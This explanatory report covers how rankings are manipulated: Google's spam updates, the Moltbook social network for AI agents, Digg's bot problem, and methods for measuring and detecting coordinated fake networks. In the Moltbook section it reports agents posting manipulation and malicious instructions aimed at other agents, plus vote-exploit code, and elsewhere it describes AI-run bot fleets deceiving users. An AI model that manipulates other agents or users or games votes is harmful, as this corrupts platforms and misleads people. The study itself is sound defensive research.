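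TrustRank suggests that a mass of new pages should have little rank, but Google probably still needs this rule for two reasons. Unusual queries have few competing pages, so even a weak page can rank well for them. Google also says it generally assumes that a page, even a new one, matches the quality of the rest of its domain, so one domain's reputation can benefit a million generated pages.

Outsiders can also benefit from a respected site's reputation by placing their pages on it, and Google has a separate policy against doing this mainly to rank higher. Outside the European Economic Area, Google's staff may penalise the pages, but within it Google may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site.

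Google's link rules cover the structures described above by prohibiting excessive link exchanges, links made by automated programs, and forum comments containing links meant to influence rankings. Paid links are acceptable if the site marks them with a tag indicating that Google should not count them.

### The spam updates of 2026

Google enforces these policies with automated systems and some human review. One of the automated systems is SpamBrain, which Google describes as its "AI-based spam-prevention system". These systems run constantly, and when Google makes a notable improvement to them, it announces a spam update. Google's status dashboard lists four in 2026, compared with one in 2025:

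| Update | Start | Time to take full effect |
|---|---|---|
| March | March 24 | 19.5 hours |
| June | June 24 | 2 days, 1 hour |
| August | August 18 | 2 days, 16 hours |
| September | September 24 | 13 days, 16 hours |

Google says little about what each update does. It would not disclose the share of searches affected by the March update, which did not target link spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google March 2026 Spam Update Unleashed (& Finished)* (2026). PPC Land found no list of targets and no new policies with the August update. Google last named an update as a link spam update in December 2022.

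*The August 2026 spam update hit rankings 82% harder* (Fernandez, 2026) reports the best independent figures for August, which come from SE Ranking, a company that tracks search positions. SE Ranking checked 100,000 US search terms the day before the update began and again just after it finished. Of the pages that had been in the top ten, 16.7 percent had dropped out of the top 100, compared with 9.2 percent over a period in late July. The update may therefore account for the difference of about 7.5 percentage points, though a single comparison period gives only a rough estimate of normal turnover. SE Ranking didn't analyse which pages or sites fell, so its figures cannot separate spam from honest pages that Google demoted by mistake.

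*Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), a set of case studies by the search consultant GSQi, gives some idea of the update's targets. It describes four unnamed sites that lost much of their visibility in search. One had mass-produced pages for many countries, filled out with AI-written text, and disappeared from the results for more than 200,000 queries. Another had copied its product listings from Amazon and disappeared for more than 14,000 queries. A third had 1.5 million pages, about 85 percent of them generated from templates. The rest included apparently genuine user contributions, but the whole site lost visibility, including those contributions.

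GSQi looked for sites that had fallen, so these cases don't show how many similar sites escaped. The sites also took a while to fall. GSQi describes spam updates as patches for spam that the main ranking system missed, so a site can collect visitors until the next update. Recovery takes months, even after the owner removes the spam.

Changes other than the spam updates also affect such sites. Taylor (2026), in *The Panda-Style Update Happened*, reports that folders and subdomains built from templates lost visibility during a broader ranking update that Google began on November 10. The title refers to Panda, Google's effort against low-quality sites in the early 2010s.

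### What feeds can borrow

The most useful lesson for social feeds is that an account should have no influence just for existing. PageRank gave every page a small baseline score, and link farms pooled the scores of thousands of pages. A feed that counts every account's likes equally rewards large groups of fake accounts in much the same way. TrustRank removed the advantage of size, even for farms nobody had identified, and researchers have since applied trust propagation to social accounts.

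Google's treatment of spammy links is also worth copying. When its systems cancel the effect of these links, the site permanently loses any benefit it had from them. A feed could subtract fake likes from the records of a post and its author, and retrain its model without them, instead of only suspending the accounts behind them. Elmas's study of Turkish trends showed how quickly operators replace suspended accounts.

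Reactions are much easier to get than links. To get a link from a trusted site, an operator has to persuade, pay or deceive whoever runs it, and site owners have little reason to link to spam. A like takes one tap, and users often give them to strangers. They may also follow or reply to a pleasant AI persona without knowing that it belongs to a fleet. A system that passed trust along likes would therefore give it to fake accounts much faster than one that passed trust along links. Even on the web, some of the weakest points are message boards and comment sections, where anyone can post.

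Feeds also have far less time than search engines to respond to manipulation. Google can take two days to apply a spam update, and the pages it demotes will usually still be online when it finishes. Twitter's fake trends took only minutes to appear, and most posts have reached their audience long before anyone could examine the pattern of reactions. A feed would have to estimate each account's trustworthiness in advance and weight its reactions accordingly as they come in.

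A new post has no trust of its own, like the 13 million sites without links, so its early score would depend on the standing of its author and of the first people to react. This makes things harder for newcomers than in search. A good new website can wait a year for its first links, but a newcomer's post about this morning's flood will be out of date before the account has earned any trust.

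## Platforms where most of the participants are machines

A feed that weights reactions by trust needs some people whose judgment it can start from, but almost every voter on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is a program. The site opened on January 28, 2026, and works like Reddit. Accounts post and comment in topic communities called submolts, and vote posts and comments up or down. They earn a reputation score called karma, and feeds rank posts by votes. People can read the site, but its designers meant only agents to post and vote.

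Most agents join Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent with the Moltbook add-on downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Moltbook's operator therefore controls both the ranking and much of the routine of the agents that vote.

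### Who controls the agents

By early February Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, an average of 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms, because all but eight of the roughly 107,000 agent-linked X accounts they examined controlled a single agent. But 98.8 percent of those X accounts had the default profile picture, and the median account had no followers, so one person could have opened many of them.

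Other evidence points to shared control. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found signs of coordination, such as duplicate posts, matching activity times or numbered names, in 13.7 percent of 27,270 agents during the first nine days. Li traced 32 percent of all comments to four accounts. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that a single script controlled them.

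Li also tried to separate agents that ran on their own from agents that a person was prompting. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, so Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between each account's posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3 percent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1 as human-influenced.

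Irregular timing is weak evidence that a person is involved, though. On February 5, in the middle of Li's two-week sample, Moltbook changed the checklist schedule from every few hours to every 30 minutes. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five more would score about 1.2 without any human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents, many of which acted several times a minute, far too fast for a person to have prompted each action.

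### What the votes recorded

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the votes on 1.3 million posts from the site's first 40 days.

| | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,312,238 | about 6.7 million |
| Upvotes | 3,156,630 | 851,483 |
| Downvotes | 19,340 | 1,084 |
| Share with no upvotes | 53.9% | 97.3% |

Downvotes made up 0.6 percent of the votes on posts, compared with 10 to 20 percent on Reddit. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A ranking that relies on downvotes to demote bad posts would have had almost no data to use.

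A post's length barely predicted its upvotes. In a linear fit, length accounted for only 0.4 percent of the variation in upvotes (correlation r = 0.063), and the number of comments accounted for 10 percent (r = 0.317). Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes carried no information about quality. This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because length is a poor measure of quality and a few posts with thousands of votes can distort a correlation. Length did predict whether a post got any reaction. Only 16.6 percent of posts with ten words or fewer got a comment or an upvote, compared with 84.8 percent of those with more than 500 words.

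The checklist probably explains much of the shortage of votes. A reference file included encouragement to upvote good posts, but the checklist did not include upvoting until about March 1. In the four days of data after that change, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, and the share of posts with one fell slightly. Other instructions had much larger effects. The same revision added an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48 percent.

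Upvotes were concentrated among a few agents. In the 40-day data, the top 1 percent of agents got 43.5 percent of all upvotes. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) reported a figure of 97 percent for the first twelve days, when one post had 886,840 upvotes. No post in the later, much larger dataset had more than 7,858, so Moltbook had probably corrected or deleted the early scores.

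The early scores were probably fake. Zhang and colleagues describe a post from the site's first days with working code that exploited a flaw in the voting system by sending 50 votes at once. They also list the four highest-scoring posts of that period, with 586,000 to 731,000 points each. Three came from a group of four accounts that Li suspects run on one script.

This changes the meaning of one of Zhang and colleagues' main findings. They report that posts containing attacks on other agents, including manipulation and malicious instructions, averaged 309 points against 51 for normal posts, and conclude that the ranking amplified the attacks. But the top four posts, all of which they class as attacks, total 2.77 million points. Zhang and colleagues detected 15,915 attacks in posts and comments combined, so even if all of these had been posts, those four would account for more than half of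 the points that attack posts received. The average is therefore little evidence of how agents voted on ordinary attack posts.

### Votes that follow visibility

When voters have little information about quality, or don't use it, they mostly vote for the posts the ranking shows them. Those votes then help keep the same posts visible, so an early lead can last indefinitely, whether it came from chance or from an operator.

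Suppose two equally good posts start with one vote each, and an operator adds eight votes to the first. Every later voter picks one of the two. A fraction q of the voters judge for themselves and are equally likely to choose either post. The others vote for whichever post they see, and the ranking shows each post in proportion to its votes so far. After n votes in total, the first post's expected share is roughly:

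share = 0.5 + 0.4 × (10 ÷ n)^q

| Voters who judge for themselves | Expected share after 1,000 votes |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 50% | 54% |
| All | 50% |

The eight fake votes hardly matter after a thousand real ones if everyone judges independently. But if nobody judges independently, the first post keeps its 90 percent share on average, however many votes follow. Under the same rule without the operator's fake votes, every final split between the two posts would be equally likely, so the winner would depend on chance.

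People also follow earlier votes. In a 2013 experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, which Zerhoudi and colleagues cite, adding a single upvote at random made later upvotes 32 percent more likely. Nobody has run such an experiment on Moltbook, but its agents seem to react to whatever the feed shows them. More than half of first comments arrived within a minute of the post, and comments shared only about 3 percent of their vocabulary with the post they answered.

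Accounts that started posting earlier had more upvotes, which fits the same explanation. Price and colleagues divided accounts into four equal groups by the date of their first post. The median was 21 upvotes in the earliest group and 1 in the latest. They point out that later accounts had less time to collect votes, and that early accounts may have had more skilled operators or less competition, so the gap does not prove that votes led to more votes.

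### Do coordinated bursts increase reach?

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tries to measure how much more attention a post gets when many agents react to it together. It defines a coordination episode as at least five different agents acting on the same post within ten minutes. In 30 days of data, the researchers found 5,479 episodes on posts, which involved 8.8 agents on average and lasted about four minutes.

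Mukherjee and colleagues compared each coordinated post with others posted in the same submolt at about the same time, and tried to match factors such as how active the author was. Coordinated posts received 506 percent more comments and votes in their first five days. They also appeared 243 percent more often in snapshots of Moltbook's feeds, which the researchers used to measure exposure. When they excluded accounts tied to Moltbook's operator, whose X account was linked to 2,328 agents, these figures fell to 365 and 105 percent. The researchers describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

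The definition of a coordinated post produces much of the first result. The dataset has 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments, about 1.8 comments per post. A post counts as coordinated only if at least five agents react to it, and the average episode involves about five times as many agents as an ordinary post has comments. Coordinated posts would therefore show a large increase in early engagement even if nobody else reacted to them.

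The exposure result avoids that problem, but a post's visibility could cause the apparent coordination rather than result from it. Moltbook's agents read similar feeds on similar schedules, so a post near the top will draw a burst of reactions from unrelated agents. If 1,000 independent agents each check the feed every 30 minutes, about 333 will check it in any ten minutes. If 2 percent of those comment on the top post, it gets six or seven comments, enough to count as a coordination episode.

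To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know each post's position in the feed just before its burst. But the snapshots were taken more than ten hours apart on average, and the bursts lasted minutes. The 31 snapshots also had only 3,100 places in total. According to the paper, 87 percent of coordinated posts appeared in at least one snapshot, which is impossible if there were 5,479 such posts, so the exposure figure was probably calculated from a much smaller number of posts.

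The data may also be of little use for studying fake votes. Price and colleagues note that Moltbook publishes vote totals but not who voted, and the number of interactions in the MoltGraph data almost exactly equals its posts plus its comments, so the bursts are probably bursts of comments. Moltbook could test the effect of votes itself by adding them to randomly chosen posts and measuring how much further those posts spread.

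### The same post 2,411 times

The clearest coordinated campaign on Moltbook hardly tried to influence the ranking. Zhang and colleagues found the same post 2,411 times under 136 agent names. It was a short piece of code that claimed units of a cryptocurrency token called CLAW, and the copies had an average score of 1.3.

Zhang and colleagues see signs that voting worked somewhat against such material. Posts with cryptocurrency keywords scored 64 percent lower than other posts, though they drew 35 percent more comments, which the researchers attribute to bots. The comparison is weak because "molt" was one of the keywords, so any post that mentioned the site could count as a cryptocurrency post. The four posts with hundreds of thousands of points also inflate one of the averages.

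Low scores for the token posts aren't evidence of resistance either, since most posts on Moltbook got few votes. The 136 accounts could have upvoted one another's copies, but the low average suggests they mostly didn't. The operator didn't need readers, because posting the code was enough to make the claim.

The copies still affected other users by taking up space. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that automated token posts made up 64 percent of everything in Moltbook's largest submolt. Ranking by votes would keep them off the top of the page, but not out of a list of new posts. On February 14 Moltbook told agents not to post cryptocurrency promotion there, and the daily number of such posts fell by 83 percent. Other posting fell too, so the share of promotional posts dropped only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent, and it rose above 50 percent after a later rule change.

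### Digg's two months

Digg had the reverse problem, because bots voted on a site meant for people. The original site opened in 2004 and let people vote links up ("digg") or down ("bury"). Fortune (2025) puts its peak at 40 million monthly users. It declined and changed hands several times from 2012, until founder Kevin Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought it in 2025. According to The Verge (2026), Rose expected AI to "remove the janitorial work of moderators and community managers."

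The new Digg opened to the public on January 14, 2026, and closed on March 14, according to TechSpot (2026). Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, explained the closure in Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Soon after the launch, the company noticed posts from search-engine spammers who had worked out that Google still gave weight to links from Digg. Like the owners of link farms, these spammers wanted links from a trusted site, and could profit even if no Digg user read their posts.

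Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but bots kept manipulating posts, comments and votes (Chowdhry, 2026, *Digg*). Mezzell, quoted in the Daily Dot, concluded that a site whose votes and comments can't be trusted has "lost the foundation" of a community. A small new site is especially exposed because it has few genuine votes to outweigh the fake ones.

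Digg's account is plausible, but the company had reason to blame outsiders. The statement also mentions the difficulty of finding product-market fit, meaning a product that enough people want. A March 13 social media post quoted by PC Gamer (2026) gives that difficulty as the reason for the staff cuts and does not mention bots. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many fake votes got through or whether they changed the front page. Voting returned to Digg in September 2026.

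### A simulated network and six changes

Researchers can rerun a platform of simulated users under different rules, which they can't do with Moltbook or Digg. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a network of 500 users, each played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a persona based on a US election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, one user could write a post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Users saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from strangers, with widely reposted posts more likely to appear.

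The network developed three familiar problems. Users mostly followed people of their own party, strongly partisan users had slightly more influence, and 10 percent of posts got 90 percent of the reposts. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes, each more extreme than a real platform would probably accept. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed user | Highest repost count | Other effects |
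|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | 243 | |
| Show strangers' posts in time order | 56 | 57 | Partisan users gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | 121 | No change in partisanship |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | 181 | Little change |
| Favour empathetic, reasoned posts | 168 | 180 | Slightly more ties across parties, less partisan influence, somewhat more unequal attention |
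| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | 169 | Users followed and reposted more |
| Hide biographies | 192 | 200 | Little change |

None of the changes solved all three problems, and most had modest effects. Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may lie more in the structure of social media than in ranking algorithms, since the problems appeared even without a complex algorithm. That conclusion is too strong for the concentration of attention, because the basic version already favoured strangers' posts with many reposts, and removing that rule cut the largest following by almost three quarters. Ranking by reactions caused much of the concentration, as in the two-post example, though partisan following had other causes.

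A simulation like this can show that a set of rules is enough to produce a pattern, and it can compare designs at little expense. It can't show that the same rules cause the pattern among people, or how large an effect would be. Larooij and Törnberg describe their findings as a starting point and warn that language models have built-in biases that are hard to inspect. They got similar results with two other models, but a single model played all 500 users in each run, so the users' judgments were less independent than those of 500 people. The network contained no fleet, so the simulation can't show which of the six changes would still work against one.

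Comparing simulations with human experiments helps only for effects that the human experiments tested. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts. Adding two news posts at random positions raised news from 1.1 to 7.6 percent of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows. Putting the two posts at or near the top raised it to 40.8 percent. An earlier experiment with people found that adding news posts had an effect in the same direction, but it did not test position, so the much larger position effect has no human benchmark. The simulated users also read the whole feed at once, so they could not have missed lower posts by not scrolling.

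Such a strong response to position would make early fake votes very valuable on a site full of similar agents. But simulated agents do not reliably predict how even real agents behave. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulated network, personas strongly shaped whom the users followed, whereas on Moltbook, 97.9 percent of agents never posted in a submolt that matched their biography.

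## How much reach fake networks have gained among people

Announcements about fake networks on platforms used mainly by people usually lead with the number of accounts, which is a poor guide to how many people outside the network saw its posts.

### A bot farm and 90 posts

In late August 2026, X said it had found a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Roughly 200 of them had been trying to turn Americans against AI data centres, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Their posts blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and some included AI-generated cartoons of operators getting rich.

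*X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, searched for the bots' posts in a Clemson database that keeps data from suspended X accounts. He used #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in the screenshots X had published, and found 90 posts, all from January. He identified at least 59 accounts with zero engagement, each of which had posted two or three times before X suspended it. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. X's announcement about the bot farm had 3.2 million views.

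Linvill's conclusion is probably right, but slightly stronger than the evidence supports. Fifty-nine accounts posting at least twice each would have written at least 118 posts, so the hashtag search evidently missed some. People also read posts without reacting to them, and X did not describe what the other 199,800 accounts were doing.

Evidence from June also suggests limited reach. At least two of the images X published had already appeared in an OpenAI report on users in China who were generating such material with ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026). SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers* reports that OpenAI found most of the campaign's posts on X got little or no engagement. OpenAI put the campaign in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which measures how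 far an influence campaign spreads. Category One covers campaigns that stay on a single platform. Linvill had also been looking for Chinese activity on the subject that month and told NPR "We haven't found much", according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026).

The accounts may have failed because X caught them early. An account that X suspends after three posts has no time to gather followers or build a history that the feed could learn from. The case is therefore better evidence of X's enforcement than of what 200 accounts could do if X left them alone for a year.

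### One success in 135 posts

A Russian operation that researchers call Matryoshka, or Operation Overload, has lasted much longer. It makes fake news videos with the logos of real media outlets and spreads them through bots. Shortly before the 2024 US election, its videos imitating the FBI and American broadcasters had fewer than 7,000 views, according to DFRLab's *Investigation* (2024). DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

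*A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) describes an analysis of 135 posts from a Russian fake news operation. Bots supplied most of the likes and reposts on 134 of them. The other, a video making false claims about the US Agency for International Development, spread widely after Elon Musk reposted it.

An operator can tolerate that failure rate if posts cost little to produce. If each post has a 1 in 135 chance of catching the attention of someone with a huge following, a campaign of 135 posts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a campaign of 400 has a 95 percent chance. The estimate is very rough, because one success in 135 tries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.02 to 4 percent. But it explains why the experts whom Oremus and Jiménez consulted thought one success probably made the campaign worthwhile for its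 funders.

It is much less clear that fake engagement produced the hit. Musk is one of the most followed people on X, so his repost alone would have given the video a large audience. The bots' likes might have helped the video reach his feed, or he might have seen it some other way.

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026) describes a similar case from October 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections. It involved a fabricated video about James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Someone had opened an X account in September under a real man's name and photo, then waited a month before posting. Fifteen bots shared the video at once, an account with 185,000 followers picked it up, and by the next day the video had more than 500,000 views. The research company Graphika attributed the video with high confidence to Storm-1516, another Russian group.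 Fifteen reposts are too few to explain 500,000 views, so most of the spread must have come from the larger account and whatever followed.

Matryoshka was active in the same campaign. On September 11 and 12, at least eight posts on X carried 16 videos with the CNN logo in which celebrities seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The Insider got the videos from Antibot4Navalny, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, but its article *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026) gives no figures for their reach. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes the Russian campaigns as a revival of familiar tactics.

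### Video networks that found viewers

Networks that make videos people want to watch have gained far more reach. The table's YouTube figures come from DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), and its figures for the Russian accounts come from DFRLab's *Cross-platform, multilingual Russian operations promote pro-Kremlin content* (2025). The New York Times counted the pro-Trump accounts, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms*.

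| Network | Accounts found | Reported audience | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made political and war news on YouTube | 26 channels | Nearly 2 billion views in total | Unnamed, with signs of coordination |
| Doppelganger and Operation Undercut on TikTok | At least 24 | Millions of views on hundreds of videos | Russian operations |
| AI-generated pro-Trump influencers on TikTok | At least 304 | More than 35,000 followers for some accounts, and more than 500,000 views for some posts | Unknown |

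The YouTube channels averaged about 75 million views each but varied greatly in size. DFRLab connected them through their shared videos, similar names and profile pictures, and matching posting schedules. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

The fleets in the simulations described earlier pushed a chosen item by reacting to it, whereas the operator of this YouTube network could publish many videos, see which ones did well and make more like them. The channels used sensational titles and thumbnails to draw engagement, so real viewers may have supplied most of the signals used in the ranking. DFRLab counted views, not recommendations, so its figures don't separate people who found the videos through YouTube's recommendations from people who searched for news of the war.

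The pro-Trump accounts resemble one another, but nobody has identified who runs them, and they may belong to many separate people copying a format that works rather than to one coordinated network. Donald Trump shared a post from one of the avatars, which again shows how much reach a single prominent person can add.

In a 2024 study, DiResta and Goldstein examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. Many of the pages belonged to spammers or scammers, and Facebook's feed showed the pages' images to people who did not follow them. One such image was among the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023, with about 40 million views. Most of the pages had no political message, and their operators wanted an audience they could sell to or send to other websites.

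These cases are good evidence that recommender systems will give AI-made material a very large audience, but weaker evidence that fake reactions can attract one. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) has the closest commercial example, relaying a report by Vulture that marketers pay networks of accounts to create buzz around songs, films and celebrities. This activity is supposedly enough to trigger the ranking algorithms and bring in real attention, though marketers who sell the service have a reason to exaggerate how well it works.

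### Romania's annulled election

The most consequential dispute over the reach of fake accounts concerns Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who campaigned heavily on TikTok, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. On December 4 the government declassified intelligence documents alleging that about 25,000 TikTok accounts had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

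TikTok told the European Parliament that it had found and removed only small networks. On December 17 the European Commission opened formal proceedings against the company over its handling of risks to elections, including the risk that coordinated accounts could exploit its recommender system.

The number of accounts doesn't show how much they contributed to Georgescu's reach. The documents also alleged that someone had paid influencers to promote him, and influencers have real followers. His videos could therefore have spread through fake engagement, paid posts that real people watched, or because many voters liked them. To separate these explanations, TikTok would have to identify the fake reactions and estimate how it would have ranked the videos without them.

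In 2025 Meta reported removing 658 Facebook accounts that targeted Romanian users, mostly by commenting on other people's posts. Meta said most of those comments had drawn no engagement from authentic users.

### Views can be fake too

People can buy views as well as likes. In a test by NATO StratCom COE, a research centre in Latvia that works with the alliance, €252 bought 206,234 views but only 200 likes. The post would look fairly successful to anyone who counted only the views.

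Comparing different kinds of reaction sometimes reveals that they were bought. In the NATO test, there was about one like for every thousand views. DFRLab found a Matryoshka post in 2024 with 291 likes and no replies or reposts. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found TikTok videos from the same operation with ten times as many likes as views, according to the Odessa Journal, which can't happen if each like comes from a person who watched the video. The institute concluded that the bots had created only an illusion of interest. The operation's posts on Bluesky averaged less than one like each.

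These checks work only on careless purchases, because an operator who buys views, likes and replies in normal proportions would pass all of them. A view count alone, such as the half million for the Talarico video, is therefore an upper limit on the number of times people saw a post, and the number of different people who saw it is lower still.

Follower and engagement counts can also understate a fake network's reach. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson study, examined a network on X in 2024 that posted only replies. Its accounts had 23.8 followers on average, most of them apparently fake, and by mid-September all its posts together had received 2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes. But a typical reply got several dozen views, because people reading a popular post also see the replies under it. At 40 views each, 100,000 replies would get 4 million views, even if the accounts had no real followers.

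### The networks nobody finds

Researchers can describe only the networks they find, and they often find them because the operator made a mistake. An early example is the fox8 botnet, described in Yang and Menczer's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). They searched Twitter for posts in which ChatGPT had refused a request and identified itself as an AI, and this led them to more than a thousand accounts. The accounts used ChatGPT to write posts promoting cryptocurrency and news websites, and replied to and reposted one another. Their coordination exposed them as a network, but software for recognising AI-written text could not tell them from human accounts. The search might have missed them if the operator had filtered out the refusals.

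This could make the average network in the record look much weaker than the average network overall. In an invented example, 90 clumsy networks each reach 1,000 people, and investigators catch 80 percent of them. Ten skilled networks each reach 500,000 people, and investigators catch one. The record then contains 73 of the 100 networks but only 11 percent of their total reach, and almost every network in it reached only 1,000 people.

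The worry isn't purely hypothetical, since operators ran the fake Turkish trends for about four years before researchers described the method. Purpose-built tools can also affect what investigators find. In *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections*, Biro describes software that the Romanian outlet Context.ro developed for the investigation and used to find more than 100 accounts and about 2,000 videos.

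Press reports probably overstate how often fake networks succeed, because journalists notice videos with half a million views and ignore the thousands that almost nobody watched. Platforms' reports probably understate it, because they include many networks that the company removed early, and a company looks better if it catches a network before it has an audience. Neither kind of report is a random sample, so averaging the two would not give a reliable estimate.

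### Estimating influence from reposts

Given a list of coordinated accounts, researchers can study who reposted whom to estimate how much those accounts influenced others. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) introduces two ways of doing this and applies them to Twitter data.

Their first method examines each post's cascade, the tree formed when one user reposts it, other users repost it from that user, and so on. They count the ordinary users who reposted directly from a coordinated account. They then calculate the highest count that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best positions in the tree:

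ρ = observed influence ÷ highest possible influence

Suppose Ana writes a post and Ben reposts it. Cara, Dan and Eve repost it from Ben, three more people repost it from Cara, and two from Dan. If three of these ten accounts are coordinated, they would have the most influence as Ben, Cara and Dan. Ben would then influence Eve, Cara would influence three people and Dan two, for a total of six. If the coordinated accounts are instead Cara and the two people who reposted from Dan, only Cara influences anyone. The total is then three, half the maximum of six, so ρ is 0.5.

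Di Marco and colleagues studied 4,116 cascades from the month before the UK election of December 2019. For each one they calculated ρ, the influence of the coordinated accounts as a fraction of what they could have had from the best positions. It was high mainly in small cascades with few coordinated accounts, and fell to about 0.1 in larger ones.

A ρ of 0.1, or a tenth of the maximum influence, can still be well above chance. On average, k coordinated accounts placed at random in a cascade of n accounts would influence k × (n − k) ÷ n people, so ten accounts in a cascade of 1,000 would influence about ten. If those ten accounts could have influenced 600 people from the best positions, a ρ of 0.1 means they influenced 60, six times as many as expected by chance. The accounts could also have been genuine, since the researchers selected them for unusually similar behaviour and party activists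 often behave alike.

The second method uses networks that combine many reposts, taken from campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. A simulation starts a message at all the coordinated accounts at once. Each account that receives it gets one chance, with a probability of 30 percent, to pass it to each user who has reposted that account before. Di Marco and colleagues compared the spread with that from the same number of accounts near the network's densely connected core, which are usually good spreaders:

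R = spread from the coordinated accounts ÷ spread from the well-connected accounts

Most of the Iranian campaigns, along with the Ecuadorian and Cuban ones, did better than the well-connected accounts. The Russian, Chinese and Thai campaigns generally had lower ratios. The number of coordinated accounts explained little of the difference (r = 0.14, p = 0.61), so the accounts' positions in the network probably mattered more. When the researchers built trees from these networks and applied the first method, most had high values of ρ. That suggests the low UK figures came from the accounts or the data rather than the method.

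R measures a message's potential reach, not its actual reach. The simulation also counts the coordinated accounts themselves as reached. In the United Arab Emirates network, they made up 37 percent of all accounts and had the message before the simulated spread began.

Both methods also leave out most of what a ranking system does. Neither includes people who saw a post but did not repost it. In the UK data, Di Marco and colleagues could connect two users only if one followed the other, so anyone who reposted a recommended post without following an earlier reposter was treated as disconnected. A fake network that reached people only through recommendations to strangers would therefore seem to have had almost no influence.

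Platforms have the missing data on how many people fake networks reach. A company that has identified a fake network could count the people who saw the network's posts, excluding its fake accounts, and count views from follows and views from recommendations separately.

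## Finding coordinated accounts

A company has to find a fake network before it can measure the network's audience. For years, most detectors judged one account at a time, using its profile, posting rate and wording to estimate whether a program ran it. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) explains that researchers began judging groups of accounts because influence operations mixed automated accounts with ones that people ran by hand, so a test for automation missed part of the operation.

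Shared control is also what damages a ranking, and you can't see it by looking at a single account. Someone who posts 80 times a day may look more like a bot than an AI persona that posts twice. But ten personas that keep posting the same obscure links within minutes of one another look suspicious as a group. Language models have made single posts even less informative. According to *Behind the Prompt* (2026), a study of Moltbook, no method can tell whether an agent or its owner was behind an individual post, though patterns still appear across populations of accounts.

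### From shared behaviour to clusters

The standard method has three steps. Researchers choose a behaviour that accounts might share, such as linking to the same site or posting in the same five minutes. They connect accounts that share it unusually often, then extract the densest parts of the resulting network. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to short videos.

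The connections need weights, because sharing a popular hashtag means little. Luceri and colleagues use TF-IDF, a formula from text search. In its usual form, it multiplies the number of times an account used an item by this factor:

ln(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that used the item)

Among 238,000 accounts, a hashtag that half of them used gets a factor of 0.7, and one that only 68 used gets 8.2. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine between their lists of weights, which is 1 if they used the same items in the same proportions and 0 if they had none in common.

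In a large dataset, unrelated accounts can share many of the same links by chance. Suppose each account posts 20 links picked at random from 10,000 equally popular ones. Any two accounts have about a 3 in 10 billion chance of sharing five or more, but 238,000 accounts form 28 billion pairs, so about eight pairs would do so. Those pairs would be scattered among unrelated accounts, while a fleet of 68 accounts that all share the same links would form 2,278 connected pairs within one group, so the last step looks for dense clusters.

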